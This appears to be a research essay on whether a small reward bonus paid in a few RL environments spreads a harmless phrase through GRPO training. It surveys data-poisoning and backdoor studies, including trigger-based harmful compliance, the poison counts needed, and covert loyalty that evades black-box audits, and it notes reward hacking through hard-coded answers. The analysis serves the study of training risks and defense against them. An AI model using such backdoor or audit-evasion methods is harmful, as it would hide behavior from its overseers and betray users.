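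Real models may also be unable to reach the ideal mixture of outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a model limited to the behaviors it can represent, and finds that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. Suppose a model could only keep its original behavior or write the phrase every time. Raising the phrase's frequency from 1% to 100% would increase the average reward by 0.0198 and the KL divergence by ln(100), or about 4.6. The gain in reward would exceed the added KL penalty once β fell below 0.0198 / 4.6, or about 0.0043.

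### How GRPO weakens the penalty

These calculations use the raw reward, but GRPO divides reward differences by their standard deviation σ and leaves the penalty unchanged. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that this is equivalent to multiplying β by σ. In a mixed group where σ is about 0.5, a bonus of 0.02 counts as 0.04. With β = 0.04, the phrase would then end at 2.7% of outputs instead of 1.6%. In an all-correct group, only the bonus varies, so σ is proportional to b. Dividing by σ therefore cancels b, and the final trait rate doesn't depend on the size of the bonus.

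The size of the bonus needed also depends on the form of the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's penalty, which was designed to estimate the usual KL divergence, has the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Under the usual penalty, resistance grows without limit as the odds of a trait rise. Under GRPO's version, it never exceeds β, so a bonus larger than β can make a rare trait much more common.

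The next table compares final trait rates for a bonus of 0.02 and a starting rate of 1% when every program passes. The third column uses GX-Chen and colleagues' solution for the swapped penalty, and the last uses Vojnovic and Yun's formula for very large groups.

| β | Usual penalty, no division | GRPO's penalty, no division | GRPO's penalty, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
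| 0.01 | 6.9% | 51% | 99.99% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 95% | nearly 100% |

For groups of two, the formula gives 96% at β = 0.04, so the result does not depend on groups being large.

Returning to the usual penalty while keeping the division does not restore the protection. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where GRPO with this penalty settles when rewards are 0 or 1. All-correct groups follow the same equation, with "has the phrase" in place of "is correct". Without the small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

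final odds = initial odds × e^(1 / (β · √(p(1 − p))))

where p on the right is the final rate. The square root is at most 0.5, so at β = 0.04 the exponent is at least 50. For a phrase that starts at 1%, no β below about 0.4 can stop it short of nearly every output. That is ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

Most runs mix all-correct groups with others, so the penalty has to counteract the average effect across groups. When only one of a group's eight responses contained the phrase, the average gap in advantage was about 0.07 at a pass rate of 50% and 1.48 at 90%. A β of 0.04 can limit the phrase's spread at the 50% pass rate, but at 90% the gap is equivalent to a bonus more than 70 times larger than 0.02.

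Developers have a reason to avoid strong penalties. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, reports that GRPO with a β of 0.04 took longer to collapse but reached substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the model too close to its starting point. The default β in Hugging Face's trainer was also originally 0.04, but later became 0.

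### Runs without a penalty

When β is 0, the factor e^(b/β) has no upper limit. If the trait doesn't reduce the rest of the reward, the idealized model eventually shows it in every output, however small the bonus. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* similarly criticizes the standard reinforcement learning objective for collapsing a language model onto a narrow range of outputs. In a real run without GRPO's division, a smaller bonus needs proportionally more steps, so the length of the run sets a practical minimum bonus size.

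One line of theory suggests that a rare trait may face opposition even without a penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a model that chooses among complete outputs, each with its own adjustable score. If p_i is the probability of output i and a_i is its reward minus the average reward, then

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

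Each output's learning signal is multiplied by its probability, so common outputs grow faster. Suppose half of all programs fail, 49.5% pass without the phrase and 0.5% pass with it. If we treat each kind as a single output, this product is about 0.25 for correct programs without the phrase and 0.003 for those with it. The phrase therefore becomes rarer among correct programs, even though programs with it earn more reward. The bonus can reverse this only after failures have almost disappeared.

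Whether this applies to a comment phrase depends on how independently the model chooses its wording and its solution. The equation treats a program with the phrase and the same program without it as unrelated outputs. A language model uses the same parameters to write both, so learning to solve the task should benefit both. If the choice of phrase is independent of what affects correctness, the common wording has no such advantage, and the bonus determines which wording becomes more common. Real models probably fall between the two cases.

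### Rewarding a word unreliably

Egashira and colleagues ran keyword experiments in which wrong answers could also earn full reward. They tested when models learn to use a rewarded word and what happens if the grader rewards it only some of the time. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The main experiments used models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, which solved about 20% of the problems before training and about 90% after training with a correct grader. The published settings list no KL coefficient, so Hugging Face's default of 0 probably applied.

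To predict the effect of a word or phrase, they define its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average, over outputs containing t, of the advantage that a correct grader would assign

A positive value means that answers containing the phrase are right more often than other answers to the same problem. The researchers estimated this from 9,216 samples of the starting model. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-token phrase that had appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs. These four runs show the range of results:

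| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread alongside correct reasoning, and accuracy then stopped improving because wrong answers containing the phrase also earned full reward. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage ruined the model. For example, when the grader rewarded "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases of this kind mostly faded, and the model learned arithmetic normally.

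The mean-gap condition does not explain why "let me verify" faded. Every answer containing the phrase received a reward of 1, while other answers averaged about 0.2 at the start, so the phrase should have spread. Egashira and colleagues say that the true reward did not reinforce it, but the reward used in training did. Under the equation from Sinha and colleagues, the phrase may have faded because correct answers without it were more common and grew faster. If that is right, even an initial reward advantage of about 0.8, forty times 0.02, can fail to spread a behavior when the model is learning the task quickly.

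The researchers also tested bonuses that the grader gave only some of the time. Accuracy had collapsed when the grader always rewarded "python". When it rewarded the word 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the collapse was no longer complete. The smaller model got worse at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a correct grader. With "Certainly", accuracy also improved as the bonus became less reliable.

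These results fit a comparison between the average reward for including the word and the average reward for solving the problem. At 80% reliability, a wrong answer containing "python" received 0.8 on average, but the smaller model could reach 85.6% accuracy by learning to solve the problems. Solving them was therefore worth more in the end, though not at the start. At 50% reliability, the model had to improve much less before solving the problems was worth more than including the word.

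A small bonus given only for correct answers does not compete with the task in this way. If the grader gives a bonus of b with probability s, its average value is s · b, and a trait that lowers accuracy from q0 to q1 is favored when s · b > (q0 − q1) / q1. For a trait that doesn't affect accuracy, the threshold is still zero at any positive s. Under GRPO, giving the bonus half the time also halves the average advantage of the only response with the phrase in an all-correct group, from 2.65 to about 1.32, so the trait still spreads, but more slowly.

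The keyword experiments give only an indirect bound on the effect of a small bonus, because the bonus they used was much larger but conflicted with learning the task.

### When only correct answers earn the reward

Other experiments by Egashira and colleagues resemble the bonus more closely, because they rewarded a trait only in correct answers. In one, the grader gave a correct answer a reward of 1 if it lacked a common mark for setting off formulas and 0 if it contained the mark. The models stopped using the mark and still learned the arithmetic. Final accuracy was 85.2% for the smaller model and 93.0% for the larger one, compared with 85.6% and 93.5% under a correct grader.

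In a more extreme version, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost all correct answers were rejected at first, so the rewarded trait was rare. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, while the larger one inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task after a delay. These experiments show that models can acquire an unrelated trait and learn the task in the same run. But they give little evidence about how small an effective bonus can be, because the reward difference between correct answers with and without the trait was 1.

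A correct grader may not remove a trait that another grader has rewarded. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty grader and a correct one. For errors that had only held accuracy back, using the correct grader once every ten steps mostly restored learning. For "python", that only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct grader every second step. In most cases, the models kept the rewarded behavior and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This would be expected if the correct grader ignores the trait, since it then rewards correct answers equally with and without it.

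A model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it never received the reward for doing so and learned the arithmetic normally.

### A deliberately small tilt

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) ran the closest test of a small reward difference while developing a way to detect whether an AI company trains on documents that users upload. They placed a marker in some documents and, when the marker was present, tilted the feedback toward answers that contained an unusual string, such as a sequence of emoji. Simulated raters normally approved an answer with a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, depending on a rough check of its quality. The tilt was at most 0.1, and only 1% of the training examples carried the marker. These examples also included an instruction to write the string, so that the model would produce it often enough to receive the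 feedback.

A reward model was trained on this feedback, and language models were then trained against it with PPO (KL coefficient 0.01) or GRPO (0.04). On two datasets, the marker raised the reward model's score for answers containing the string by 0.48 and 0.53. It had a much smaller effect on the language models, raising the log-probability of the string by about 0.08 and 0.12, which made the string roughly 8% and 13% more likely. Task scores barely changed.

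Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel that passed on 17 to 23% of the reward model's bias, and say this is consistent with a KL penalty. The percentage is a change in log-probability divided by a difference in reward, so it does not apply to other settings. The penalty is too weak to explain such a small effect by itself. At β = 0.04, the closed-form rule predicts that a reward difference of 0.48 would eventually raise the log-odds by 12.

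Limited training is a more likely explanation. The models made one pass through the data, and very few examples rewarded the string. The effect weakened when the share of marked examples fell to 0.5%, and it almost disappeared at 0.1%.

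## How many environments have to pay the bonus

The calculations so far mostly assumed that every environment gives the bonus. A trainer who buys environments from several suppliers is more likely to end up with a few that reward "nice and tidy" among many that ignore it. We can measure how many environments give the bonus as a share f of the total or as an absolute number.

In a training set of fixed size, the number of environments that give the bonus determines their share of the set. If 40 out of 4,000 environments give it, the share is 1%. If the trainer then adds 36,000 environments without the bonus, the count stays at 40 but the share falls to 0.1%. The added environments should weaken the effect if it depends on the share, and make no difference if it depends on the count. Researchers have tested this mostly on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a training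 set.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to implant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this test, the behavior was writing gibberish.

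The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful runs ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference, yet the outcome changed little. Backdoors also took hold at similar points in training, once the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

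A second set of experiments varied the share of poisoned samples more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers resumed training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples made the switch about equally often, even when the share differed.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. The amount of clean data hardly mattered. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the language switch, it passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned samples at all three dataset sizes, which again spanned a factor of 100. For the Llama runs they fitted the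 equation

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the number of training examples and k the number of poisoned ones. Solving it for a success rate of 50% gives about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. The required number grows roughly as log log n, which for practical purposes is hardly at all. The researchers caution that many other equations would fit the same range.

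A plausible reason for this is that gibberish followed the trigger wherever it appeared in training, and another billion tokens without the trigger did not change that. Ordinary text training should work differently for a trait with no trigger. A model trained to imitate documents learns to reproduce their frequencies, so if 1% of comments contain "nice and tidy", it should learn to write the phrase in about 1% of comments. Adding clean documents would lower that rate, so the right measure is the share of documents that are poisoned.

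### Limits on a fixed count

The figure of 250 applies to one backdoor in one training setup. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning instruction data, found effects from only 10 poisoned examples, but success depended on their content. Models generalized more readily from years and locations than from people's names, and examples that mentioned the target five times worked better than those that mentioned it once. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to covertly favor one party, and also built an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor for comparison, which started working between 640 and 832 samples. The covert loyalty appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of tests at poison shares of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%, with no clear trend.

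The number also depends on training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell by a factor of 16. Poisoned samples were less effective when many were packed into the same batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate steps on them. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean samples that followed eventually brought the success rate close to zero.

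Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, it answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and everyone else's in English. When they held the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the mix, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and disappeared when all the data was poisoned.

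Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear whether the German goes with the name or with the task of writing lists. The ordinary lists settle the question. In a simple regression model of this, the fraction of the trait that the student learns approaches

1 / (1 + c / n_p)

as the trainer adds unlimited clean data of the same kind. Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and c is a constant that reflects how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the name. The poisoned share goes to zero in this limit, yet the result depends only on the count.

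The experiments also showed that a minimum number of poisoned examples was needed. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 led to German answers 18% of the time and 5,000 did so 72% of the time. Near that minimum, adding more clean examples weakened the effect. With 500 poisoned examples, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% alongside 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% alongside 200,000, when a batch contained 0.32 poisoned examples on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, Clarke and colleagues found no such decline, even when the average fell to 0.48 per batch.

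Some harms do depend on the share of training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much the model's loss on clean text increased. The increase followed a power law, C · ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share. They prove that a should be 2 in a smooth problem. The clean model's parameters minimize the loss on clean data, so a small step in any direction barely raises it, and moving the parameters by an amount proportional to ε raises it by only about ε². Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples carrying much of the signal.

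The same reasoning suggests why a trait can change while quality barely does. If the grader ignores a comment phrase, the phrase's starting rate is not an optimum. A parameter shift proportional to the share of environments with the bonus therefore changes that rate in proportion to the share, not its square, so the change need not be negligible.

### Poisoned preferences and poisoned tasks

Before verifiable rewards became common, research on poisoning reinforcement learning focused on preference data, the human judgments of which of two answers is better that are used to train a reward model. Studies usually measured the amount of poisoning as a share of this data. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to implant a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request, and the attack failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate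 Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes the results of a later benchmark, PoisonBench, as showing a log-linear relationship between the share and the effect, with marked effects even from small shares. The tilted feedback in the previous section also had less effect as its share fell.

These percentages are hard to compare with a count. Souly and colleagues point out that the earlier post-training studies often reported a ratio and did not examine how success changed with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) also reports a percentage. Its attack's success rate rose from 0% on clean data to over 80% when 2% of the reasoning examples used for training were poisoned. That rise could depend on either the share or the count, because raising the share in a dataset of fixed size also raises the count.

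The most relevant experiment for training on graded tasks is in *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026). They added 200 poisoned samples to sets of 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, or 1.5% to 2.5% of each set (the abstract says less than 2%). They trained five models with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data. With the trigger present, the trained models gave harmful answers 60.5% to 76.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% to 24.6% before training. Without the trigger, they refused about as often as models trained on clean data, and their task performance was about the same.

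Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while holding the poison constant, and report that the backdoor performed similarly at every scale. When they trained on the 200 poisoned samples alone, the success rate was within four percentage points of the rate with clean data added, across all fifteen combinations of model and task. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 samples for a similar effect. Poisoning preference data was the least effective of the three methods they compared.

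In this kind of training, a few poisoned tasks can be enough to teach a model a harmful behavior, even among thousands of clean ones. But Guo and colleagues gave the model a large reward for the harmful behavior and penalized refusals. A bonus of 0.02 gives a much weaker training signal in a group that contains both right and wrong answers. Under GRPO, the signal comes close to theirs only when every answer in the group is correct.

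They used a trigger, as Souly and colleagues did. Clean tasks don't contain the trigger, so they neither reward nor punish what the model does when the trigger is present. A phrase in a comment, by contrast, can appear in any program, so the effect of the other environments depends on whether the phrase changes their rewards.

### What an environment teaches on each visit

A poisoned document is fixed text that contains the unwanted behavior every time the model reads it, so reading 250 documents once gives the model 250 demonstrations. An environment grades whatever the model happens to write, so at first most visits to an environment with the bonus provide no training signal about the phrase. As the phrase spreads, more groups contain it, and visits to the same environment provide that signal more often.

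The relevant number is therefore how often training visits paying environments, and this depends on how the trainer sets the length of the run. Take the 40 paying environments again:

| Length of training | Paying groups, 4,000 tasks in the set | Paying groups, 40,000 tasks in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passes through the set | 400 | 400 |
| 1,000 steps of 256 tasks | 2,560 | 256 |

If the trainer makes a fixed number of passes over the environments, adding more makes the run longer but doesn't change the number of visits to those that give the bonus. The number of environments that give the bonus is then a better guide than their share of the total. If the number of steps is fixed, added environments displace some of those visits, so the share matters. The language models in the 250-document experiment were trained on each document once, regardless of dataset size, which corresponds to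 the first row.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, with 256 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task, and 1% of the tasks come from environments that give the bonus. Those environments supply 2,560 groups and 20,480 graded outputs. If the phrase appears in 1% of outputs throughout the run, about 198 of those groups (7.7%) would contain it. Under GRPO, the bonus carries the most weight in groups where every output is correct. At a pass rate of 90%, about 85 of the 198 groups would be all correct. At a pass rate of 50%, the expected number is less than one.

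| Share f | Paying groups | Groups with the phrase | Of these, all-correct at a 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 256,000 | about 19,800 | about 8,500 |
| 10% | 25,600 | about 1,980 | about 850 |
| 1% | 2,560 | about 198 | about 85 |
| 0.1% | 256 | about 20 | about 9 |

These numbers assume the phrase stays at its starting rate, so they understate the total opportunities if it spreads. The 198 groups and the 250 documents are not directly comparable, so the smaller number doesn't show that the dose falls just short. The groups are comparisons among the model's own outputs, while the documents are texts to imitate, and the learning rates and behaviors also differ.

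### What dilution does to growth

Let P be the average push that a paying environment gives to the log-odds of the trait, and O the average push from all the others. Both depend on the current trait rate p. One training step then gives

change in log-odds = η · [f · P + (1 − f) · O]

where η is the learning rate. If the other environments are indifferent to the trait, O is zero on average and only the first term remains. A share of 1% then has the same effect as a learning rate a hundred times smaller. The trait follows the same S-shaped curve as before, stretched over a hundred times as many steps:

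steps needed at share f = (steps needed if every environment pays) / f

If few environments give the bonus, a real training run may end before the model learns the trait. When 1% of environments give it, 1,000 steps reinforce the trait only as much as 10 steps in which every environment does. In Prime Intellect's run, the word "midnight" took 18 steps to appear in half of all responses when every task rewarded it. It would need about 180 steps if 10% of tasks rewarded it, and 1,800 if 1% did. These figures only illustrate the scaling, because the reward for "midnight" did not depend on success at the task.

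The rule also implies a constant count. If the trait needs t steps when every environment pays, and B is the number of tasks per step, then at any share it needs

(t / f) · (f · B) = t · B

visits to paying environments. The share cancels. For an unopposed trait, diluting the paying environments postpones the takeoff without changing the number of paying visits it requires. This agrees with the near-constant counts in the backdoor experiments, although here it follows from a model of the training process in which nothing pushes back.

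Chance sets another practical limit, because having fewer environments give the bonus weakens its effect but doesn't remove the noise from the others. Take the earlier pass rate of 90% and trait rate of 1%, with 256 tasks per step. If 1% of environments give the bonus, it adds a total of about 0.23 per step to the advantages of programs with the phrase, while mixed groups throughout the batch add a random sum of about 3.4 in either direction. The random sums partly cancel over time, so the accumulated bonus matches the typical accumulated noise after about 220 steps. After 1,000 steps, the bonus has contributed about 230 and chance about 110. At a share of 0.1%, the bonus would take about 22,000 steps to match the noise. The phrase could therefore appear to spread in one run but not in another that differs only in its random seed.

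Proportional slowing assumes that updates add up, which is only approximately true with the optimizer Adam. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If only the rewarded phrase produced gradients for some parameter, the average would shrink in proportion to f but the typical size only in proportion to √f, so a 1% share would slow that parameter by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Most parameters of a language model serve many purposes, which should keep the slowing closer to 100. On the other hand, Clarke and colleagues saw learning fail in some runs when batches contained less than one poisoned example on average. The run above would start with only about 0.2 groups per step that both reward the phrase and contain it. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues used fixed examples and no reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether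 GRPO has a similar weakness.

### When the nominal share misleads

A filter that discards groups with equal rewards can raise the effective share of environments that give the bonus. Suppose 99% of programs pass and 1% of environments give the bonus. When 1% of programs contain the phrase that earns it, these environments make up about 2% of the groups that survive the filter. When half of the programs contain the phrase, they make up about 11%. The trainer would still find that only 1% of the environments in the training set give the bonus.

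Environments that give the bonus also differ in how much they influence behavior in the others. *SimHack* estimated from recorded GRPO runs how much rewarding a shortcut on one programming problem increased the tendency to take shortcuts on others. In one of its test environments, the most influential problems elicited hard-coded answers, which were initially rarer than simple wrong solutions but eventually dominated training. Four problem orderings chosen with the simulator's help delayed this takeover by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Neither the share nor the number of exploitable problems explains this difference.

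A few examples of the phrase in the fine-tuning data could also prepare the model to use it, much as the cheating examples did in *Countdown-Code*. The model would then need fewer visits to environments that reward the phrase in order to learn it.

### When the other environments push back

Dilution can reverse the outcome if the remaining environments oppose the trait, because then O is negative. Suppose they subtract a small amount δ from the reward of correct programs with the phrase, and the trainer does not divide by the group's standard deviation. If pass rates are the same everywhere, the phrase spreads only if

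f · b > (1 − f) · δ, which means f > δ / (b + δ)

With a bonus of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.0002, the threshold is about 1%. A penalty a hundredth the size of the bonus can therefore offset it if the other 99% of environments apply the penalty.

In all-correct groups under GRPO, the size of such a penalty cancels out, just as the size of the bonus does. The outcome depends on how many groups reward the phrase and how many penalize it, so the threshold for f is one half. A slight but consistent penalty in most environments would easily outweigh a bonus in 1% of them. A length penalty is a weaker safeguard because program length varies for many reasons, and the phrase accounts for little of that variation.

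Failures caused by a trait lower reward in every environment, including those that give no bonus. Without the division, the average bonus over all environments is f · b, so a bonus of 0.02 in 1% of environments averages 0.0002. If programs without the trait pass 80% of the time, the trait lowers average reward once it reduces the pass rate by more than about 0.016 percentage points. A bonus in a small share of environments is therefore much less of a concern for a habit that sometimes breaks code than for a harmless phrase.

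A KL penalty also opposes the trait, since it applies on every task while the bonus applies only on some. If the model uses the phrase equally often everywhere, the closed-form rule from the previous section becomes

final odds = initial odds × e^(f · b / β)

With b = 0.02, β = 0.001 and a starting rate of 1%, the phrase ends up in nearly every output when all environments give the bonus, but in only about 1.2% of outputs when 1% of them do. Dilution may also restore some protection under GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At a pass rate of 90%, the average gap in advantage falls from 1.48 to about 0.015 when 1% of environments give the bonus, which is less than a β of 0.04. Dilution gives no protection when β is 0, and it protects less if the model learns to recognize the environments that give the bonus, because it can then use the phrase only there.

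Souly and colleagues offer some evidence that training directly against a learned behavior weakens it quickly. They took GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples substantially reduced the backdoor's success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30%. Plain environments contain no comparable examples.

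### Varying the share and the bonus together

No published experiment appears to vary both the share of paying environments and the size of a small bonus in language-model training. The closest is a driving-simulator study in which Rathbun and colleagues gave agents extra reward for a chosen action when a trigger was present. They varied the poisoned share and the reward constant separately, holding the constant at 40 or the share at 0.5%. Their attack exceeded 95% success with a share of 0.25% and a constant of 40, and came close to 100% with a share of 0.5% and a constant of 20. An older method reached only 57% with a share of 0.5% and a constant of 40, so how the rewards were assigned evidently mattered as much as the share or the constant. These constants are also far larger than a bonus of 0.02.

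One GRPO experiment with language models used a small signal, but it was present in every group. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge model with a favorite animal score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by a student model. The judge's preference accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judge's total effect on training. After 80 steps, the student's own preference had moved toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of models, animals and kinds of list, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. The result is some evidence that GRPO can pick up a weak, consistent signal, but it doesn't show what would happen if only one task in a hundred carried that signal.

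An experiment could test how the effect depends on the size of the bonus and the share of environments that give it by varying both. Without division by the standard deviation, the two should multiply, so a bonus of 0.02 in 1% of environments should have the same effect as a bonus of 0.0002 in all of them. With the division, and on tasks the model nearly always solves, cutting the bonus tenfold should change little, while cutting the share tenfold should make the trait take about ten times as long to spread.

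## Whether the trait appears outside the environments that rewarded it

A bonus in 1% of environments matters more if the phrase "nice and tidy" turns up in every program the model writes than if it stays in those environments. The model uses the same parameters for all tasks, so an update that makes the phrase more likely in one program tends to make it more likely in another. The size of this effect depends on how much the model's internal representations of the two situations overlap.

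### How an update on one task reaches another

A simple model makes this overlap concrete. Describe each kind of task by a list of numerical features x, such as whether the text is Python, whether the model is writing a comment, and whether the prompt follows a certain supplier's template. Let the log-odds of the phrase be a weighted sum of these features, z = w · x. An update on a paying task A moves the weights w in the direction of x_A. This also changes the log-odds on another task B, and the ratio of the two changes is

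transfer ratio = (change in z_B) / (change in z_A) = (x_A · x_B) / (x_A · x_A)

If A has four features of equal strength and B shares three of them, the ratio is 0.75. Comments in Python programs appear in similar contexts whoever wrote the task, so the ratio between two suppliers' Python tasks is probably close to 1. It should be lower between a Python program and an email. A real network has far more features than anyone can list, and they change during training, so a trainer has to measure the ratio.

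The next table starts the phrase at 1% everywhere and shows how common it becomes on tasks that never pay.

| Transfer ratio | Rate elsewhere when paying tasks reach 50% | Rate elsewhere when paying tasks reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 98% |

With a ratio of 0.5, the phrase spreads to other tasks mostly after it has become common on the tasks that reward it, so a check halfway through the run would miss most of the spread.

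Training on the other tasks does little to reverse this spread. The phrase doesn't affect the score from a plain pass/fail grader, so any use of it that spreads to these tasks through the shared parameters tends to persist.

The trait can also stay confined to the environments that rewarded it. If those environments have a distinctive feature, such as an unusual prompt template, much of the update may go into weights that matter only when that feature is present. A penalty for the phrase on other tasks would strengthen this separation, because it lowers the shared weights while the bonus keeps raising the ones tied to the feature. A KL penalty also favors separation. If the model can tell the environments apart, the closed-form rule applies to each one separately. With a bonus of 0.02 and a β of 0.001, the ideal model writes the phrase in nearly every program where it earns the bonus and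 in 1% of programs elsewhere. When β is 0, nothing in the objective favors this outcome over one where the phrase appears everywhere.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented accidental case of transfer comes from OpenAI, which published its investigation in April 2026. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. A second analysis found that creature words were especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for that personality, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, called for playful language.

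The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If the words had no effect on the score, the expected figure would be about 50%.

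OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. When a word is rare, multiplying its rate by a given factor adds a fixed amount to its log-odds, whatever the starting rate. Equal relative growth therefore corresponds to a transfer ratio close to 1. The large difference in ChatGPT between Nerdy and other responses is compatible with this, because the prompt itself made creature words more likely. Since most of the goblins appeared under Nerdy, looking only at where they appeared would have missed the habit's growth elsewhere.

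The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model can learn the habit from such examples without any reward. It then starts the next round of reinforcement learning showing the habit more often, so if the habit is rewarded, it takes over sooner.

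In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

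This case is good evidence that a style reward can change behavior outside the condition it applies to, but not that a bonus of 0.02 would do so, because OpenAI did not publish the size of the reward difference and describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high". It also did not publish the starting rate, the training algorithm or the share of training that used the Nerdy prompt. The persistence in GPT-5.5 could come from imitation alone. The parallel rise during training is better evidence of direct transfer, but OpenAI reports no comparison run without the reward, so something else in training could also have favored creatures.

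### Training on a single problem

Experiments with one training task show transfer more clearly, because no other task was ever rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, using GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Each batch held 128 copies of one problem, with 8 answers sampled per copy, so each step used 1,024 graded attempts at the same question. When the problem was an algebra exercise about wind pressure on a sail, accuracy on a 500-problem benchmark rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one raised accuracy to 75.2%.

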